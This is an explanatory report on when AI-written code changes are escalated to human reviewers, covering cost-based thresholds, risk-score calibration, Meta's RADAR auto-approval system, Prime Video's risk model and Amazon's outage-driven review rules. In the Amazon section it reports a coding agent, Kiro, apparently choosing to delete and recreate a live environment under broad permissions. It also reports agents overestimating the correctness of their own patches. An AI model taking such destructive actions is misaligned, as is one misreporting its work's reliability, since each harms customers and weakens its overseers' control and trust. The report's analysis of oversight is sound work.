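# When AI-written code must go to a human: escalation paths and risk thresholds in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure

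## What an escalation threshold is and how one is calculated

Companies fix faults, add features and adjust settings in the software they run, often many times a day. Each proposed modification to the software, configuration or data of a running system is a change. (Meta calls it a diff; many others say pull request.) The usual safeguard is code review, in which a second engineer reads the change before it goes live. Coding agents, which are AI systems that take a task described in words and then write, run and test the code for it, strain this safeguard because they can produce changes faster than people can read them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed agent-written changes in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received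 no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, much the same as for human-written changes.

Organisations that let AI write code have to decide which changes may go live on automatic checks alone, which need a person, and who that person is. Escalation means sending a change to a person, or to someone more senior or more independent, instead of letting it proceed. The threshold is the value or condition that makes escalation compulsory.

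Take one change. An online shop asks a coding agent to tidy up the function that rounds delivery charges. The agent rewrites twelve lines, every automated test passes, and the change could be live in minutes without anybody having read it. It is probably fine. If it isn't, some customers pay the wrong amount until someone notices, and the shop spends $15,000 on refunds and staff time. Now put the same twelve lines into the software with which a trading firm prices its orders. The agent is no more likely to have slipped, and the tests are as good as before, but a wrong price could cost $100 million in a morning. (Both sums are illustrations, not estimates from real firms.)

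### Triggers, paths and powers

An organisation can make escalation compulsory in three ways. A category trigger escalates a change because of what it touches, regardless of its predicted risk. A score trigger escalates a change when a model's estimate of its risk passes a set value. An event trigger escalates a change after something happens, such as a failed test, an alarm or an outage caused by a recent change.

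Real systems combine thresholds based on categories, scores and events. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules under which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lets some AI-written changes go live without human review. Code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company financial reporting, goes to a person because of its category. A machine-learning model called Diff Risk Score rates how likely each change is to cause an incident, and changes beyond a cut-off also go to a person. If a set of standing instructions for Meta's coding agent causes an incident, Meta can permanently bar those instructions from producing changes that skip human review.

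An escalation threshold determines only whether a change goes to a person. A rule that doesn't also specify who that person is and what they may do can look stricter than it is. For example, a company might require human approval for every change to its payments database but let the engineer who gave the agent its task approve the result, so the change gets no independent review. Reviews like this are common. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent; the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. They add that whether agents' changes appear to get more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer is counted as a reviewer or as the author.

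The reviewer's power matters as much. At Meta, some changes wait for a person's approval, others go live after a delay during which a person can reject them, and some human-written changes are reviewed only after they go live. A reviewer who rejects a bad change before it goes live can prevent the whole loss, but the same reviewer can only limit the loss afterward. An escalation path sets in advance the order of people or bodies a change goes to and the power each has to approve, reject or stop it.

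### The cost rule

There is a formula for deciding whether to escalate a change. Let p be the probability that a change is faulty, and L its severity, measured as the money lost if a faulty change goes live. Let d be the reviewer's detection rate, the share of faulty changes the reviewer recognises as faulty, and c the cost of a review.

If nobody reads the change, the expected loss is p × L. If somebody does, the organisation pays c for certain and still suffers the faults that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Subtract the second amount from the first, and review pays when

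p × d × L > c

The threshold is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

p* = c / (d × L)

Suppose a review costs $150 and reviewers catch half of the faulty changes. For the shop, with L at $15,000, p* is 150 / (0.5 × 15,000), or 2%, so a change with a 3% chance of being faulty is worth reviewing but one with a 1% chance is not. For the trading firm, with L at $100 million, p* is 150 / (0.5 × 100,000,000), or 3 in a million. At that fault rate, a million reviews would cost the firm $150 million and prevent 1.5 losses of $100 million on average, saving the same amount.

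Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, order a test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Code should also have an upper threshold, so that a change that is almost certainly faulty goes straight back to the agent without taking a reviewer's time.

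The simple formula leaves out the cost of a reviewer wrongly rejecting sound work. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives a formula that includes it. When the cost of these false alarms is zero, that formula reduces to p × d × L > c for a change that the system would otherwise let through. Including the cost raises the threshold. If the shop's reviewer wrongly returns one sound change in ten, at $500 of wasted work each time, p* goes from 2% to about 2.6%. The cost of a review may also differ for AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. If cost rises in proportion, the shop's $150 review becomes $168 and its threshold, without the false alarms, becomes 2.2%. These corrections affect the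 threshold much less than L does, because L can vary by a factor of thousands between two files in the same company.

If every change had the same p and the same L, the formula would say to read either all of them or none. Factories decide whether to inspect incoming parts in the same way, using the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a bad one through. A threshold can sort changes only if the organisation can tell them apart. Scores separate changes by p, while categories separate them mostly by L. Events change the estimate of p, since a source of changes that caused an outage last week is probably worse than its earlier record suggested.

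A change that clears the threshold may need more than one review. Say the trading firm's change has a 1% chance of being faulty, and the expected loss is $1 million if nobody reviews it. One reviewer who catches half of all faults cuts that to $500,000. A second, equally good reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's cuts it by another $250,000, at a cost of $150. On these numbers, human review is clearly worthwhile. It is harder to decide who should review the change, how many reviewers to use, and whether they are independent enough of each other and of the author to miss different faults.

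### How much evidence a threshold needs

The shop needs evidence that the failure rate p is below 2% before it lets changes through unread. Even if n AI-written changes have gone live and none has failed, p may be above zero. The chance of n clean changes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore take 3/n as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the rule for n above 30 and recommends it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

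For the shop, 3/n reaches 2% at n = 150, and a busy team can collect 150 failure-free changes in a few weeks. The trading firm needs 3/n to reach 3 in a million, which takes a million failure-free changes, or nearly three years at 1,000 a day. A single failure in that time would cost $100 million and raise the number of changes required to about 1.6 million. The count also assumes that the changes resemble each other, that somebody notices each failure, and that the same AI model writes all the code, so a record built with one model doesn't apply to its replacement.

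A 95% confidence bound is arguably the wrong standard here, because the cost rule calls for the best estimate of p, not the worst believable one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a cautious upper bound in a decision calculation can backfire, and recommends using whatever prior information exists. In code review, inflated estimates for one kind of change could draw reviewers away from another kind that needs them more. Suppose instead that a firm has no prior information and treats every value of p as equally likely. After n clean changes, its average estimate of p is 1/(n + 2), which falls below 2% after 49 changes and below 3 in a million after about 333,000. Both requirements are about two thirds lower than at 95% confidence, but the trading firm's is still out of reach. A firm with strong prior reasons to expect only a few failures per million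 could manage with fewer clean changes, but it would need other evidence to support that expectation.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli found the same limit in aviation. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it first failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also tried models that extrapolate from the faults testers have already removed. For one program, the models implied that testers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

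This is why high-stakes fields tend to escalate by category. When L is large enough, nobody can collect enough evidence to put a change below the threshold, so the decision no longer depends on a measured p. It depends on whether the change touches the dangerous system, which a simple script can often check from a list of files. Ordinary fault rates also support escalating by category. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (Shahini, Bartel and Pohl, 2025) used two open-source projects in which 8% and 13% of changes were labelled defective. Those rates are tens of thousands of times higher than 3 in a million, though most of those defects would have cost far less than $100 million. The alternative to checking each change is to gather evidence about the tool that wrote it, which aviation calls tool qualification.

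Categories don't separate minor changes from major ones, so a corrected spelling mistake in a comment goes to the same reviewer as a new pricing formula. The trading firm can accept this at $150 per review, provided it has enough reviewers.

### When reviewers run short

The cost rule assumes that a review is always available at cost c, but often no reviewer is free. Adams and colleagues report that the share of changes at Meta that get a review within 24 hours has been falling as AI raises the volume of code.

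Yu and colleagues prove that the best way to use a fixed number of reviews is to rank changes by expected saving, p × d × L − c, and review from the top until the reviews run out or the saving reaches zero. Ranking by p alone gives a worse order. If a review costs $150 and detects half of faults, a change with a 10% chance of a $15,000 loss has an expected saving of $600, while one with a 0.1% chance of a $10 million loss has an expected saving of $4,850. The second change should be reviewed first, although it is a hundred times less likely to be faulty.

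A shortage of reviewer time also raises the threshold in practice. Suppose that 100 of the shop's changes exceed 2% on a given day, that the team can read only 40, starting with the highest p, and that the fortieth has a p of 5%. The working threshold is then 5%, regardless of the written policy, and changes between 2% and 5% either wait or go live unread. The fortieth review costs $150 and averts $375 of expected loss, so the shop would gain from more reviewer time. The gain shrinks with each added review, because the remaining changes have a lower p.

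The choice of reviewer for each case can also matter. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) describes a method for assigning suspected bank fraud cases to simulated teams of nine analysts, each with a limited workload. The method estimated each analyst's chance of error, then searched for the allocation with the lowest total cost across the team. It reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average.

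Reviewers may also tire as escalations rise, which would lower d. In a simulation that assumes such fatigue, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found that escalating every action let more dangerous actions through than escalating a moderate share. The model can't establish a safe escalation rate because its fatigue curve is assumed, not measured in people. But it does show that sending every doubtful case to a human carries a risk that the simple formula leaves out.

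The formula can also set the threshold too high. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* criticises the medical thresholds for assuming that a test's detection rate is fixed. Many tests give a reading on a scale, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is, so doctors who follow the formula test too little. A code reviewer can similarly reject a change on weaker evidence when its source has a bad record. If reviewers do this well, the true threshold is somewhat below c / (d × L).

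### When the score is wrong

Score triggers depend on an estimate of p for each change. The estimates rank well if faulty changes tend to get higher scores than sound ones. They are calibrated if the scores match the actual fault rates, so that about 80% of changes with a score of 0.8 turn out to be faulty. Good ranking is enough to pick the 40 riskiest changes of the day, but the cost rule also needs calibration because it compares the score with a fixed number.

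Shahini and colleagues tested three models that predict defects in code changes and found that the average gap between score and outcome ranged from 2 to 35 percentage points. Standard methods of rescaling the scores helped the worst model a good deal but did not help consistently across the three. Even the smallest gap is as large as the shop's whole threshold, although an average over all scores may overstate the error near the cut-off. If the shop's scores run three points too low, changes with a true risk between 2% and 5% go live without human review. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that, with a perfect reviewer, a constant bias in either direction raises expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more.

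Ranking a model's errors more accurately does not always lower the cost of escalation. Yu and colleagues built a risk estimator for a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon, and set the cost of a missed warm day at 100 times that of a review. The estimator ranked the model's errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did. Yet using it cost the equivalent of 0.567 reviews a day, against 0.416 for a rule based on the model's confidence, and it sent 44% of days to a person, against 31%. The threshold for escalating a day that the model called safe was a 1% risk, and the estimator had only 1,195 examples from which to learn to estimate a risk that small.

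AI models show the opposite failure when they judge code. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate the chance that a finished patch was correct, on 100 software tasks. Agents built on GPT-5.2 Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of the patches were correct. A routine statistical rescaling removed nearly all of that calibration error but did not improve the ranking: given one good patch and one bad one, the agents would score the good one higher only about 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the percentages are dated, but the distinction between calibration and ranking still applies. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, found the same problem in four small open models, whose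 recalibrated confidence predicted little beyond the average pass rate. Such a score is nearly the same for every change, so a threshold based on it again escalates everything or nothing.

Test conditions can also make a score look more reliable than it is. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) compared models' confidence that their code was secure with the results of attacks on it. The models, all older or smaller ones, were overconfident, and their calibration was worse on realistic projects with many files than on self-contained exercises.

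If an organisation lets the agent decide when to ask for help, instead of using a separate score, it gets a threshold that nobody chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and recorded when they acted and when they escalated. Some models were as likely to act as to escalate when the accuracy was just over 50%, while others still preferred to escalate above 90%. Neither size nor model family predicted these differences. Of two models told that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, this information alone helped one, and it helped both when they could also reason at length. Training one model to work out the expected cost explicitly brought its choices almost entirely into line with the rule, as long as it had a reliable accuracy figure to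 start from.

Meta's Diff Risk Score avoids part of the problem by using percentiles as cut-offs. At P50, the half of changes with the lowest scores can qualify for automatic approval, and at P20, the lowest fifth can. A percentile cut-off needs no calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and it keeps the reviewers' workload predictable. However, it does not show how likely a change at the cut-off is to contain a fault. If Meta computes its percentiles on current changes and a new AI model makes all of them twice as risky, half will still qualify at P50.

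## Meta: a risk score decides which changes a person reads

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) system approves low-risk code changes without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues, who described it in May 2026, present it as a response to a shortage of reviewers. Over one year, the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase, and the changes that people submitted roughly doubled in length. RADAR removes the changes least likely to cause problems from the review queue so that people can spend their time on the rest.

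### The route from submission to release

RADAR first sorts changes by source. Some come from deterministic scripts, which make the same mechanical edit across many files. A person approves the script once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI reviewer. AI tools also make bulk edits, under a configuration that engineers have vetted. Meta's coding agent, RACER, produces changes from runbooks, which are instructions for a recurring job such as deleting unused code. All other changes come from people, who may have used AI to write them.

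Next come the exclusions, which are category triggers. Whatever its source, a change goes to a person in any of these cases:

- it touches open-source code;
- it touches code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes executives answer for the controls behind their company's accounts;
- another rule already requires additional reviewers.

An AI-written change must also come from a source that Meta has admitted to RADAR. Meta admits only sources with a record of safe, uncontroversial changes that engineers rarely had to undo. For runbooks, RADAR checks the past 60 days for problems and caps daily changes at 10 to 2,000, depending on the runbook.

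RADAR also has eligibility rules for the author of a change. The author must be an engineer, an engineering manager or a data scientist, or have committed more than ten changes in the past year. They must also belong to an on-call rotation, whose members take turns responding when something breaks. Software interns need 60 days of employment. RADAR excludes unfinished or rejected work, anything submitted during a code freeze, and changes that contain listed phrases or modify listed files.

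Changes that get this far must pass a percentile cut-off on the Diff Risk Score, with P5 the strictest.

| Source of the change | Score cut-off | AI reviewer reads it | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic script | None | No | Approving the script beforehand |
| AI bulk edits and most other AI sources | P20 | Yes | Objecting during a delay |
| AI runbook with a clean 60-day record, on an approved list | P50 | Yes | Objecting during a delay |
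| Human author | P5 | Yes | Reviewing after release, or nothing |

An agent's default cut-off is ten times looser than a person's, probably because a runbook repeats one narrow job, so its record is decent evidence about its next change, whereas an engineer's next change could be anything. Organisations within Meta can change these defaults. Adams and colleagues mention one that loosened its cut-off for bots so far that the score effectively stopped filtering changes, which left the decision to the AI reviewer. Elsewhere they list P50 and P20 for the same organisation, so the published thresholds may not match what every team does.

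The AI reviewer is a language model that reads the code itself. It looks for patterns that are usually safe, such as removing dead code, adding log messages or updating tests, and for signs of risk, such as a change to business logic that needs human judgement. It can approve a change to what the software does only if it judges the change correct and low-risk. The change goes to a person if the model finds even one risk signal or if its confidence is below 8 out of 10. That scale suggests that the model rates its own confidence. If so, the score may be too high, because the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident about their own patches. An overconfident reviewer can't overturn an earlier stage's rejection, but it could wrongly approve a change that the earlier stages let through.

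Finally, RADAR runs deterministic checks, such as automated tests, that don't rely on a model's judgment. An AI-written change that passes then waits for a set delay, during which a human reviewer can still reject it. If nobody does, the change counts as approved, even if nobody has read it.

If a person wrote the change, however, it can go live as soon as it clears the P5 cut-off and the other checks, and a colleague reviews it afterward. If the change also meets RADAR's stricter criteria, RADAR drops the later review. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

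### How Meta built the score

Meta developed the Diff Risk Score for code freezes, periods when it holds back changes because an outage would do unusual damage (Black Friday) or because few engineers are around to fix one (weekends). *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes the history. At first Meta blocked every change, and engineers objected when theirs could not have hurt any user. Managers then had experts list the riskiest parts of the codebase. On past data, these lists would have blocked 27.3% of changes, including 38% of those that caused a serious incident.

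Statistical models did better when set to stop the same share of changes. A model that scored each file would have caught 56% of the incident-causing changes, and one that scored the change as a whole would have caught 60.8%. Both were logistic regressions, which add up weighted features to produce a probability. In the second model, the strongest predictors were whether one of the changed files had an earlier incident, whether the change was to Meta's core code, and how many lines changed.

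More reviewers and more test coverage also predicted more incidents, probably because engineers test and review hardest where they already expect trouble, and the model had no measure of that expectation. Meta could not deploy a score that seemed to discourage testing. Many of the features were closely correlated, so the team could replace the problematic ones with others that predicted incidents about as well.

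*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) replaces the regression with a language model. The team started with a model already trained on Meta's past changes and trained it further on changes labelled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they had not. The risk score is the probability the model assigns to "1" when given a new change's title, test plan and code. The team tested the model on 181,052 later changes from one part of Meta, 305 of which had caused incidents. Flagging the highest-scoring 10% of changes caught 42.3% of the 305, compared with 27.9% for the regression. Flagging the highest-scoring half caught 88.5%, compared with 84.6%.

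Meta's labels are unusually good because its experts trace each incident to its cause, while most research on defect prediction guesses the cause from later fixes. The raw scores are probably far too high to read as probabilities. Only 0.23% of the training changes had caused an incident, but the team rebalanced the data until about one in six had. Training on such a mix tends to inflate the scores, though the model may still rank changes well enough for a percentile cut-off.

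During a freeze the score also sets off an escalation path. An author whose change is over the cut-off can wait for the freeze to end, rework the change to lower its score, or give a reason why it can't wait. Mockus and colleagues report what happened over three days of record traffic in July 2023:

- 74% of changes landed (joined the shared codebase) without interruption, and the system stopped the other 26%;
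- 8.8% landed after the author gave one of a set of pre-approved reasons;
- 1.0% went to someone else for approval, and 0.28% got it.

Authors got about a third of the stopped changes through by stating a reason, and very few reached a second person. The check slowed authors down more than it provided independent review. That may have been enough, since Meta had no serious incidents in those three days.

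Over the following winter freeze, the system stopped 16% of changes. Compared with the winter before, 42% more changes landed and incidents fell by 52%, though other changes at the company between the two years may explain part of the difference. Meta reported in August 2025 that it had found 19 uses for the score, and that during one sensitive period in 2024 more than 10,000 changes landed that would previously have had to wait. The score can also be used to add scrutiny. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested a workflow in which changes in the riskiest 5% get an extra reviewer and a warning that authors can bypass.

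RADAR relies more heavily on the score than a freeze does, because a low score helps a change skip review by a colleague, whereas a change allowed through a freeze has normally been reviewed already. The accuracy figures above come from changes made in 2023, before agents wrote much of Meta's code, so they are weak evidence of how well the score ranks agents' work.

### What a percentile fixes and what it leaves open

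Adams and colleagues illustrate the score with a case in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that would cause incidents. Working out how much risk remains also requires the share of all changes that cause incidents, which Abreu and colleagues measured at 0.17% in their test data. At that rate, 170 of every 100,000 changes would cause an incident.

The rule flags 10,000 changes, which contain 102 of the 170. The other 90,000 contain 68. A flagged change then has about a 1% chance of causing an incident and an unflagged one about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,300. The 60% is more optimistic than the results that Meta has published for a 10% cut-off, and the measured figures leave more incidents behind:

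| Share of incident-causing changes caught by flagging 10% | Caught | Missed | Risk of an unflagged change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (illustration) | 102 | 68 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 42.3% (language model, 2023 data) | 72 | 98 | 1 in 920 |
| 27.9% (regression, 2023 data) | 47 | 123 | 1 in 730 |

Reviewers get 10,000 changes in every row, regardless of how many incidents are missed. If a new coding agent doubled the base rate to 0.34% and the ranking stayed as good as in the illustration, reviewers would still get 10,000 changes, but missed incidents would double from 68 to 136.

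Under the cost rule, if a review costs $150 and reviewers catch half of faults, reading the average flagged change pays when an incident costs more than about $29,000. Reading the average unflagged change pays only above about $400,000. Flagging 10% is therefore roughly right when an incident costs between those amounts. A percentile cut-off doesn't account for the cost of an incident, so it can flag too few changes in a system where an incident costs millions.

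In practice, the workload is less fixed than the example implies. For the freezes, Meta ran its model over three to six months of past changes and set the cut-off at the score that the desired share of them exceeded. The cut-off stays the same until the next update, so if agents start to produce changes that score higher, the system flags more of them, which is safer than flagging fewer. The next update raises the cut-off and returns the flagged share to its target. A worse case is an agent that makes mistakes of a kind the model has never learned to associate with incidents. Its scores don't rise, the flagged share stays the same, and the first sign of trouble is the incidents. If RADAR's cut-offs work in the same way, it depends on event triggers, such as the rule that bars a runbook after an incident, to respond to these mistakes.

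### How far the results go

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, with a peak of 25,000 reviews in a day. Engineers reverted (undid) RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and the production incident rate was one fiftieth that of other changes. Both differences were statistically significant.

Selection is a bigger concern than chance. RADAR picks changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. In the 2023 data, the riskier half of changes by score contained 88.5% of those that caused incidents and the safer half 11.5%, so even without RADAR the safer half's incident rate was about one eighth of the riskier half's. The exclusions, the P5 and P20 cut-offs and the vetting of runbooks must widen that gap further. It is unclear how much of the remaining drop to one fiftieth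 is due to the AI reviewer.

The choice of denominator may also make RADAR look safer than it is. The rates are per change reviewed, and RADAR itself did not land 38% of the changes it reviewed. Some of these presumably landed later with human approval. If none did, and the comparison group includes only landed changes, then RADAR's incident rate per landed change is closer to one thirtieth of the comparison group's, and its revert rate is a little over half.

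Meta's system is meant to select changes so safe that reading them would be a waste, so the absolute incident rate matters more to Meta's own decision than the ratio. Meta hasn't published that rate, but it can be roughly estimated. If other changes cause incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, one fiftieth of that is 0.0034%, or about 18 incidents in 535,290 changes. At $150 each, human review of the 331,720 changes that RADAR landed would have cost about $50 million. If all 18 incidents came from those changes and reviewers had caught half, review would have cost more than $5 million per incident prevented. Some incidents at Meta may well cost that much, but the typical one caused by deleting dead code surely doesn't.

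Human review might not have prevented even half. In a short footnote, Adams and colleagues say that experts went through all the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean that ordinary review would have missed them too. In the cost rule, d for these faults would then be close to zero, and review would do almost nothing to prevent them. The finding is convenient for Meta, and it rests on the opinion of experts who knew how each case had turned out. But hindsight usually makes a fault look easier to spot, so knowing the outcome may have biased the experts against this finding.

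The evidence on moving the threshold is much weaker. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's approval rate increased to 60.31% after Meta relaxed a cut-off from P25 to P50, but they don't give the earlier rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. They also conclude that safety did not suffer, citing the same ratios of one third and one fiftieth. But those ratios pool all 535,290 changes from before and after the move, so the pooled incident ratio might still look excellent even if incidents had doubled afterwards. Meta needs the incident rate for changes between P25 and P50, since those are the ones the new cut-off also admits.

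The median time from submitting a change to closing it reportedly fell by "over 330%", which can't be right as written because no duration can fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than four times as long. Median review time fell by 35%.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their limitations section. Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. It expanded the rollout and revised the rules during the study, and other alterations may have coincided with the new threshold. Both measures are imperfect because engineers can fix a fault without declaring an incident, or revert a change purely as a precaution. When several changes land close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a fault. Adams and colleagues also note that Meta has one large shared codebase with extensive automated testing, and that RADAR handles only changes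 of low to medium complexity. A company with less thorough tests could get worse results from the same thresholds.

They also note a loss that incident counts don't measure: with less human review, engineers have fewer chances to learn what their colleagues are doing to the code. After analyzing who reviews whose work, they judge this loss acceptable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those that people typically review. They warn that this may not hold as RADAR's coverage grows.

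The obvious remedy is a randomised trial that sends a random half of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers and compares the two halves. On the rough figures above, even if the trial covered as many changes as RADAR has landed so far, the half without human review would contain only about nine incidents. If reviewers caught half of the faults, the other half would contain four or five, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reverts are more common and would give a clearer answer. A trial could also concentrate on changes near the cut-off, where the case for skipping review is least certain and incidents should be more frequent.

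### A copy for open-source code

RADAR excludes open-source changes, but engineers at Meta liked it and wanted it for PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine-learning library. PyTorch (2026) announced in May that it would build its own version, and it was using one by November, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

Anyone can propose a change to PyTorch, so the plan limits automatic approval to maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the files in question. This is stricter about the author than Meta's internal rule, under which an engineer with a suitable role and an on-call rotation can qualify. It also means that an outsider, or an outsider's agent, can't get a change approved automatically by fooling the AI reviewer. In May, PyTorch still refused AI-generated code in its main repository if no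 person had read it, and asked authors to read and answer for every line. If maintainers follow that rule, the author is the only person who reads an automatically approved change.

### Prime Video's risk model

Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, has the problem that Meta had before the Diff Risk Score. It freezes all changes around live events such as Thursday-night American football, although only about 5% of changes lead to incidents. Kurup, Suh and colleagues, in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, built a model in 2026 to pick out the risky ones for a person to check. (The 5% is about 30 times Meta's 0.17%, but the two companies define and count incidents differently.)

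They worked backward from Amazon's post-incident reports to the changes responsible, and found 149 risky changes and 2,831 others. Their best model flagged 79% of the risky changes at Prime Video and 88% of those in a public collection from Apache's open-source projects, for an average recall of 0.83. At Prime Video it flagged roughly 127 of the 2,980 changes. About 117 of those were risky, and it missed 32 other risky changes.

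Prime Video's model caught 79% of risky changes by flagging about 4% of all changes, while Meta's language model caught 26% by flagging 5%, but the two tests were not equally hard. Abreu and colleagues trained Meta's model on older changes and tested it on newer ones, which is how a live system has to work. Kurup and colleagues split Prime Video's data without regard to date, so their model could learn from changes made after the ones it was judging. Their risky changes also came from the 40 software packages with the most incidents. If the safe ones came from a wider range, the model may partly have learned to recognise the packages. They had not yet tried it on live deployments, and planned to run it silently alongside real events first.

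The model's performance depended far more on the structure and complexity of the code than on the size of the change. All 28 of its features came from the change itself and none from the author's history, which protects engineers' privacy and lets the model work on new projects. Kurup and colleagues removed groups of features in turn and compared F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct). The full model scored 0.846. It scored 0.809 with only the structure and complexity features, such as how deeply conditions are nested, and 0.565 with only the size features, such as lines added and deleted. Removing the size features made no real difference.

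On that evidence, a rule such as "changes under 20 lines need no review" would use the weakest signal available. In Meta's regression, however, the number of lines changed was among the strongest predictors, and complexity added almost nothing once the other features were included. The models and codebases differ too much to say which result is more general. An organisation that wants to exempt small changes should probably test the exemption on its own incidents first.

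Kurup and colleagues also asked language models to judge the risk directly, much as RADAR's AI reviewer does. Given a few examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, caught 78% of the risky changes at Prime Video, nearly as many as the purpose-built model, but raised more than five false alarms for each risky change it caught. In a system like RADAR, a false alarm only sends a safe change to a person for review. The more serious errors would be the 22% of risky changes that the model passed as safe, which are a good reason to keep the risk score and the exclusions as checks before the AI reviewer. Current models may well miss fewer.

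Prime Video used a risk-score threshold of 0.2, which gave the best F1. F1 weights precision and recall equally, although the team argued that missing a risky change is worse than flagging a safe one. If the scores were calibrated, and a review cost $150 and caught half of all faults, the cost rule would give a threshold of 0.2 only if an incident cost $1,500. For a $1 million incident, the threshold would be 0.0003, and a person would have to check nearly every change.

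## Amazon: extra reviewers for critical retail systems after outages

Amazon's retail division has used a list of important systems to trigger extra review, a simpler method than Prime Video's model. In March 2026, after outages that stopped customers from ordering, it reportedly required two reviewers for changes to about 335 systems. Amazon's cloud division had already added a review rule after an incident with a coding agent. Much of the detail comes from journalists who saw internal documents or spoke to unnamed employees, and Amazon disputes part of it.

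### The Kiro incident

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their spending, went down in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

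Amazon blamed user error. An engineer was working under a misconfigured role, or set of permissions, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with none. A spokesperson told The Stack that the role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. Amazon also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

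These accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests, because Amazon's reply addressed the cause and the scale but not whether Kiro deleted anything. Kiro may well have chosen a drastic fix, and the role's permissions may have let it carry the fix out. The permissions matter more for escalation because they determine whether an agent's bad idea reaches a live system before anyone else sees it. Kiro's request for authorisation is a weak safeguard here because it goes to the engineer who assigned the task.

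Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This category trigger applies whether or not AI is involved. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a peer approves access once and the agent then works for hours, nobody independent has reviewed the decision to delete.

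The Financial Times reported a second incident. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* links it to Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon first called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. There is too little public information about the incident to test any rule against it.

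### The March outages

The retail site had at least two serious failures in the first week of March 2026. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. According to NDTV, which relays a Business Insider report based on internal documents, this caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was part of the cause. On 5 March a second outage cost 6.3 million orders. Somebody had put a change into production without using the formal process for documentation and approval. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* adds that US orders fell by 99% that day. (It attaches a six-hour outage to 2 March, whereas Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, places it on the 5th.)

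Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology, reviewed the failures at a weekly operations meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times reported that he had told staff about a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on their AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, cites both that report and Amazon's denial that it requires this.

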